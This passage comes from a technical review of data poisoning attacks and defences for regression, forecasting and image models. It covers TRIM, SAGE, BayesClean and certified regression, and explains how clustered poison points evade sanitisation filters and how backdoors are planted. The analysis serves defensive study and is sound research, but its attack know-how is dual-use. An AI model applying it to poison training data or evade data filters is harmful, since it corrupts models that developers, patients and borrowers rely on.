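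The attacker alters the past values to bring the forecasts close to a chosen series, but the model cannot produce every series. For example, no change to Monday's and Tuesday's values can produce forecasts of 1, 10 and 10, because the model always predicts 4.4 after 1 and 10. Linear regression has a similar limit, since three points chosen by the attacker may not lie on a straight line.

In a test on natural gas prices from 2014, one attacker wanted two peaks in a ten-day forecast and another wanted two dips. Both could only increase past values, by a total of at most 0.1. The first attacker came very close to the best achievable forecast, while the second produced one dip but largely missed the other. The model could produce a forecast with both dips, but only through changes the attacker was not allowed to make. Raising and lowering a forecast can therefore differ in difficulty even when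 the two targets mirror each other.

This attack changes only the inputs to a fixed model, so it isn't data poisoning in the sense used here, despite the paper's title. In *Optimal Attack Against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, Chen and Zhu (2020) likewise steer forecasts along a chosen path by changing the environment the model observes.

*Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time* (Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues, 2019) studies the corresponding training attack. The learner turns a series into training records by pairing each value with the values before it. One altered value serves as the response in one record and as a feature in several others, so the attacker cannot alter the records independently. The attacker follows the gradient through both the conversion and the training, aiming to bring the model's parameters close to a chosen set of values.

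The researchers tested it on 100 artificial series of 100 values each, using models that take the previous seven values as input. They measured the loss as half the squared distance between the trained and chosen parameters. For the nearest targets, at a distance of 1.294, the loss without an attack would be 0.84. The attack with the smallest budget reduced it to 0.39 on average, and an attack with eight times that budget reduced it only to 0.29.

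Alfeld and colleagues find it surprising that the loss grows much faster than the distance to the target, and suspect an unknown cause. Much of the growth occurs because the loss depends on the squared distance. From the nearest target to the farthest, half the squared distance rises by 0.31 without any attack, and the loss under the smallest attack rises by 0.33. They also measure how far the model moved by subtracting this loss from the distance, which mixes a squared quantity with an unsquared one. The experiment supports the claim that an attacker can pull a forecasting model towards chosen parameters, but it is a poor guide to how far the attacker can pull it.

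### Some values are easier to reach than others

An experiment with a single target value can be misleading. *TrojanTO* (2025) plants backdoors in models that output continuous actions, such as the forces at a simulated robot's joints. The attack's success rate depended strongly on the target action. Targets at the ends of the permitted range, 1 and −1, consistently gave success rates close to 100%, so the study also tests other kinds of target.

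One possible reason extreme targets are easier to hit is that software often cuts off outputs at the ends of their range. If the range is 0 to 1, an attacker who aims for 1 hits the target even when the model overshoots, while an attacker who aims for 0.3 can miss in either direction. Researchers can test every label of a classifier, but with a continuous output they have to choose a sample of targets. A sample of extreme values would make attackers look more precise than they are.

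## Which defences work against which objective

An error-maximising attack usually leaves signs in both the trained model's performance and the training records. It raises the error on ordinary data, so a developer who keeps a trusted test set and knows how earlier versions of the model scored on it will notice the change. The most damaging poison points also tend to lie at the edges of the feasible range, with labels or responses that disagree with the clean data. The higher error doesn't show which records are false, but as Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out, a developer who detects poisoning may discard the whole training set, and the attack then fails.

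A targeted attack may leave neither sign. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so one extra mistake lowers a network's accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, trained undefended networks on 20 poisoned versions of this data set for each attack they studied. The accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.09 points, which is too large for anyone to have noticed one more mistake. The attacker's chosen picture may not even be in the test set. In regression, a targeted attack on a linear model with many features can cause similarly little collateral error.

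### Filters for a classifier's training data

The most common defence is data sanitisation, in which a filter scores each record by how unusual it is and discards the highest-scoring records before training. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five filters on linear classifiers.

| Filter | Records it discards |
|---|---|
| L2 | Those far from the average of their class |
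| Slab | Those far from the average of their class along the line that joins the two class averages |
| Loss | Those that a model trained on all the data fits badly |
| SVD | Those that lie outside the main directions in which the data vary |
| Nearest neighbour | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

These filters stopped every earlier attack that Koh and colleagues tried. Those attacks had not been designed to evade the filters, so Koh and colleagues developed three attacks to evade them.

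The new attacks place the poison points close together. If six poison points are identical, each has five neighbours at distance zero, so the nearest-neighbour filter does not flag them. Clustering also helps against the loss filter, because a model that fits one point in the cluster fits them all. The other filters depend on broad properties of the data, such as class averages, which a few poison points hardly change. The attacks maximise the test error within the limits these filters set on where a poison point may lie.

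Clustering poison points need not weaken an attack. Koh and colleagues prove this for two-class SVMs and logistic classifiers when the filter accepts a fixed, convex region for each class. An attacker can then use copies of just two poison points, one in each class, to produce any parameters that many different poison points could produce.

Despite the filters, the attacks raised a linear SVM's error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews, using 3 poison points per 100 clean examples. In the comparison of data sets described earlier, the same amount of poison raised the error on Enron by about 32 percentage points without a defence. The set-ups may differ, but filtering seems to reduce the damage without preventing it.

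The attacker in these experiments has perfect knowledge, including of the test data, but Koh and colleagues report that the attacks remain strong without it. They also warn against relying on a stronger penalty for large parameters. The penalty limits the influence of any one record, but it also makes the model less able to fit the poison points without changing its other predictions. The study of hyperparameters described earlier found that re-tuning the penalty limited the damage, but the re-tuning used trusted data.

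An error-maximising attack on a classifier can use points that look normal individually. But it still has to raise the overall error, so a trusted test set can help detect it even when outlier filters fail.

### Removing poison aimed at one picture

To defend against a targeted attack, a developer has to find the poison points without relying on the error rate. People are poor at spotting them: Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poison images with altered pixels but correct labels.

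SAGE, the defence that Han and colleagues propose, starts from a few images that an expert has carefully checked. In the main experiments on CIFAR-10 there were 22 of them, two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poison images. The defence works as follows:

1. Train a network on a separate collection of photographs, CIFAR-100, to place similar images close together in its feature space.
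2. Compare each unchecked training image with all the checked ones in that space.
3. Give each checked image a weight that grows with its similarity to the unchecked one.
4. Remove the unchecked image if the confirmed poison images have at least half of the total weight.

For example, if each of the 20 clean images has a weight of 1 and each of the two poison images has a weight of 15, the poison share is 30/50, or 60%, and SAGE removes the image. The 22 checked images are too few to train a classifier on, so SAGE uses them only for comparison.

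Han and colleagues tested SAGE against feature collision, gradient matching and bullseye polytope, an attack that surrounds the target with poison images in feature space. Each attack altered 500 of the 50,000 training images. The table gives the results when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 16. Deep k-NN removes images whose labels disagree with those of similar images, and EPIC drops images whose training gradients are unlike those of the others.

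| Attack | Success, no defence | Success, SAGE | Success, Deep k-NN | Success, EPIC | Images removed, SAGE | Images removed, EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 769 | 9,190 |
| Bullseye polytope | 100% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 832 | 9,237 |
| Gradient matching | 95% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 897 | 20,174 |

Each success rate comes from 20 attacks, so 5% is one successful attack, and the small differences between defences mean little. The defences differ much more clearly in how many images they remove. SAGE found more than 480 of the 500 poison images on average, whereas EPIC discarded about 40% of the training set to reach the same attack success rate against gradient matching.

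SAGE still reduced accuracy in the gradient-matching test, from 94.9% without a defence to 89.9%, a large fall for a defence that removed less than 2% of the images. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only about half of the poison images but lowered the success rate of bullseye polytope from 30% to 10%. It was less effective against some backdoors, one of which still worked on 46% of the images with a trigger, down from 94%.

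The main difficulty with SAGE is obtaining the two confirmed poison images it needs. A targeted attack hardly changes overall accuracy, so a developer may have no reason to investigate, and ordinary inspection misses most of the poison. SAGE therefore seems best suited to cleaning a data set after someone has discovered part of an attack. It also relies on the remaining poison images resembling the confirmed ones. An attacker could vary the poison images more, though each might then be less effective. Han and colleagues leave tests of such attacks to future work.

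### How TRIM fits a regression model

In regression, a record's residual, its distance from the model's prediction, provides a natural measure of how unusual it is. Jagielski and colleagues use residuals in a defence called TRIM. If the training set has N records, of which n are clean, TRIM works as follows:

1. Choose n records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Calculate the residuals of all N records.
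3. Keep the n records with the smallest residuals and refit the model to them.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the training loss stops falling.

A record discarded in one round can return in the next. The loss never rises between rounds, and there are finitely many ways to choose n records, so the procedure always ends. In the experiments it took a few dozen rounds at most.

The toy dose predictor, which gives every patient the average training dose, shows how this works. The clean doses are 3, 4, 4 and 5 mg, and an error-maximising attacker adds a dose of 10 mg. If TRIM starts with 4, 4, 5 and 10, the first prediction is 5.75 mg. The 10 has the largest residual, so TRIM replaces it with the 3, and the prediction returns to 4 mg. The other four possible starts give the same result.

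Now suppose the attacker wants a prediction of 4.5 mg and adds a dose of 6.5 mg. If TRIM starts with 4, 4, 5 and 6.5, the first prediction is 4.875 mg. The genuine dose of 3 mg is 1.875 mg away from it, but the false dose is only 1.625 mg away, so TRIM keeps the false record, discards the genuine one and stops. The prediction stays at 4.875 mg, which is further from the clean value of 4 mg than the 4.5 mg predicted without a defence. The other four possible starts remove the false record, so this moderate attack succeeds only if the random start leaves out the 3 mg dose.

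### TRIM against Huber regression and RANSAC

Jagielski and colleagues compared TRIM with several older defences. Huber regression uses squared error for small residuals and a loss that grows linearly for large ones. RANSAC fits a model to a random sample of records and tries another sample if too many records lie far from the model. RONI, developed for spam filters, rejects records that make the model worse on a validation sample.

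Against the strongest gradient attacks in Jagielski and colleagues' study, TRIM's MSE was within 1% of the clean model's in every test with ridge regression and LASSO, except for LASSO on house prices, where it was 6% lower. Huber regression's MSE was up to 1,295 times as high as TRIM's, RANSAC's up to 75 times and RONI's up to 71 times. In the study's ridge regression examples, Huber regression produced an MSE 3.28 times that of the undefended model, and RONI produced one 18% higher than the undefended model's. RANSAC reduced the MSE, but it was still 4.66 times the clean model's.

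Jagielski and colleagues say the older methods failed because the poison points resemble the clean data. But many of the points lie at the edges of the feasible range, which gives them leverage. Huber regression doesn't limit leverage, and this may better explain why it failed.

TRIM had two advantages in these tests. The attacker computed the poison points against an undefended model, without trying to evade TRIM. TRIM also takes the number of poison points as an input, and a real developer rarely knows that number. Some poison remains if the developer's estimate is too low, while an estimate that is too high makes TRIM discard genuine records, starting with those that fit the model worst, such as patients who need unusual doses.

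### What TRIM's guarantee leaves out

Jagielski and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Let α be the number of poison points per clean record, p/n, and assume it is less than 1. Suppose TRIM finds the best possible choice of n records and parameters. There are then at least (1 − α)n clean records on which

MSE after poisoning ≤ (clean training loss)/(1 − α).

Keeping exactly the n clean records is one possible choice, so the best choice can't have a higher loss than the clean model. At most αn of the records it keeps are poison, so at least (1 − α)n are clean. The total squared error on these clean records can't exceed the total on all the records kept, and dividing by the number of clean records kept proves the bound. With 20 poison points per 100 clean records, the limit is 1.25 times the clean loss. With 25, which is a poisoning rate of 20%, it is 1.33 times.

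TRIM may stop before it finds the best choice, as in the example with the false dose of 6.5 mg, and the proof doesn't cover that case. Even when TRIM does find the best choice, the bound is on average error, and that average leaves out up to αn clean records. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the average over the remaining clean records should be close to the average over all clean records when α is small, but an attacker can influence which records TRIM leaves out.

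Suppose 10 of 100 patients carry a rare gene variant, and the model's only feature records whether a patient has it. The attacker adds 10 identical false records of carriers with a very high dose. TRIM has to discard 10 of the 110 records. Discarding the genuine carriers gives a lower loss than discarding the false records, because the model can fit the identical false records perfectly but can't fit the genuine carriers exactly, since their doses vary.

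The guarantee still holds, because the other 90 patients' predictions haven't changed. But every carrier now receives the false dose, whereas ordinary least squares would have predicted a dose halfway between the false one and the genuine carriers' average. A defence with a guarantee about average error can therefore protect a targeted group less than no defence would.

### Attacks that take detection into account

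In their January 2026 study, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues add the risk of detection to the attacker's outer objective. In general terms, the attacker maximises

q × (error on validation data) − (1 − q) × (risk of detection),

where q is between 0 and 1. When q = 1, this is an ordinary error-maximising attack. As q falls, the poison points move closer to the clean data and each does less damage, so the attacker may need more of them. The attacker doesn't have to know which defence the developer uses, because the risk term only measures how unusual the poison points look relative to a clean model.

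Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested linear regression on four data sets, covering loans, heart disease, house prices and appliance energy use, and neural networks on the loan and heart disease sets. Poison made up up to 45% of the training set. Jagielski and colleagues considered rates above 20% unrealistic for most attackers, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that someone who can break into one sensor can often break into many others of the same model.

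The defences compared were TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, which looks for records whose training gradients are unusual. Each defence's score is the percentage by which it reduced the poisoned model's test error. A negative score means that the defence increased the error.

At q = 0.1, where the attacker cares mostly about avoiding detection, the values were negative for most of the defences. Even at q = 1, some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the data was poisoned, and made the model worse above that. Huber regression did badly on every data set except appliances. The defences did worse overall with neural networks than with linear regression.

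Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that enough poison moves the model so far that clean records have larger errors than the poison points. The running example with 100 clean records agrees. Suppose the clean MSE is 1 and the attacker places the poison points at x = 3, each 4 units above the clean line. Fitting the line to all the records gives these squared residuals.

| Poison points | Poisoning rate | Squared residual of each poison point | Average squared residual of clean records |
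|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 4.00 | 1.40 |
| 20 | 17% | 1.78 | 1.71 |
| 40 | 29% | 0.64 | 2.02 |

A defence that discards the largest residuals will remove mostly poison when there are 10 poison points, but mostly clean records when there are 40. The poison points lie far above the clean line, so even an attacker who makes no effort to hide them can defeat this defence by supplying enough of them.

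The defences' settings may explain part of the poor performance. Some defences need to be told how many points to reject. Except in one artificial example, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set these to discard 40% of the training data, whatever the real poisoning rate. When only 10% of the data is poison, at least three quarters of the discarded records must be clean. In the 2018 tests, however, TRIM received the true number of poison points. The newer results don't show that TRIM would fail as badly with a good estimate of that number, but a real developer might not have one.

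### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, a defence that doesn't require such an estimate. It uses Bayesian linear regression to predict each record's response, with a standard deviation that measures the prediction's uncertainty. This uncertainty comes from both the scatter of the data and doubt about the model's parameters. BayesClean accepts records whose responses are close to the prediction, relative to this standard deviation, and rejects the rest.

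The model estimates the scatter from the training data. If poison points don't fit the same line as the clean data, the estimated scatter grows. BayesClean then accepts a wider range of responses, so it is less likely to reject clean records as the amount of poison increases. TRIM, by contrast, always discards the number of records the developer specified.

In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss poison points at a poisoning rate of about 24%, even though it was given the number of poison points. BayesClean still removed them at 30%. On the real data sets, BayesClean was competitive with the other defences at low poisoning rates when the attacker made no effort to hide. It did better than most of them when poison made up more than about 20% to 30% of the data, including when the attacker tried to avoid detection. A defence called DUTI also did well, except on house prices, but it requires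 a small set of trusted records.

In the experiments, BayesClean kept only records within half a standard deviation of the prediction. If the scatter follows a bell curve and there is no poison, this would discard about 62% of the clean data. The published rule also compares the absolute value of the response with the upper end of the accepted range, instead of measuring the response's distance from the prediction. With a prediction of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, it would accept a response of −2 but reject one of 2.6. This may be a slip in the notation, but anyone using the method should check it.

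BayesClean also relies on a linear model. When Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used it to protect neural networks, it was competitive in most cases, but defences still made some networks worse. The attackers in these tests didn't design their poison points to evade BayesClean specifically, so its results may be too favourable, as TRIM's were in 2018.

All this evidence comes from one team, which designed both the attack and the defence and tested them on four data sets, the smallest with 253 training records. The team presents most results as plots without exact figures, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size. Every attack was error-maximising, so the study doesn't show whether BayesClean would protect a particular patient or borrower from a targeted attack.

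### Guarantees for individual predictions

Hammoudeh and Lowd criticise guarantees such as TRIM's for limiting the mean error without protecting any single prediction. Their alternative, certified regression, guarantees that an individual prediction will stay within chosen limits unless the attacker adds or deletes more than a certain number of training records.

Certified classifiers can use voting to guarantee that a few poison points won't change a predicted label. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one submodel on each, and uses the label that most submodels choose. A fixed rule assigns each record to a part, so adding or deleting one record can change only one vote. The guarantee holds when the winning label's majority is too large for those few changed votes to overturn.

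Numerical predictions rarely agree exactly, so submodels can't vote for them in this way. Hammoudeh and Lowd solve the problem with a tolerance. For an upper limit ξ, each submodel in effect votes on whether the prediction should be at most ξ. The final prediction is the median of the submodels' predictions, so it stays at or below ξ as long as more than half of them do. If there are T submodels, where T is odd, and V of them predict at most ξ, the number of submodels the attacker can change without pushing the median above ξ is

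R = V − (T + 1)/2.

Suppose five submodels predict doses of 3.5, 4.0, 4.2, 4.6 and 5.5 mg, and a doctor considers anything from 3 to 5 mg acceptable. The median is 4.2 mg. Four predictions are at or below the upper limit, so R = 4 − 3 = 1 for that limit. All five are above the lower limit, so R = 5 − 3 = 2 for that one. The smaller value, R = 1, applies to the whole range, so an attacker who adds or deletes one record can't move the median outside the range.

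Because the final prediction is a median, a submodel that predicts 6,000 mg counts no more than one that predicts 6 mg.

This calculation assumes that a single false record can make a submodel predict anything, which is often too pessimistic. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore also calculate how many changes each submodel can withstand without crossing the limit. If every submodel in the example needs at least three changes to cross it, the attacker needs at least six to push two of them across, and the guarantee rises from one record to five.

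The method guaranteed that up to 50% of test predictions would stay the same when the attacker could change 1% of the training set, and up to 30% when the attacker could change 4%. These are the highest figures across the regression and classification data sets. The remaining predictions might also stay the same, but the method does not guarantee it.

The guarantee applies whatever the attacker's aim, so the developer doesn't have to know which prediction the attacker wants to change. The guarantee requires no assumptions about how the data are distributed, and the submodels can be of any type. The reduction also works for other voting methods. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) uses it to guarantee that a prediction stays within its limits when an attacker changes a certain number of features.

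This protection requires many submodels, each trained on only part of the data. If one false record can change one vote, a guarantee against 100 false records requires at least 201 submodels. With 10,000 training records, each submodel would train on only about 50, which would probably make its predictions less accurate. The more detailed calculation can reduce the number of submodels, but the developer still has to balance accuracy against protection.

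Choosing the tolerance involves a similar trade-off. A range of 3 to 5 mg still allows an attacker to raise the dose from 4.2 to 4.9 mg. A range narrow enough to exclude 4.9 mg would contain fewer of the submodels' predictions, so the attacker would need fewer false records to break the guarantee.
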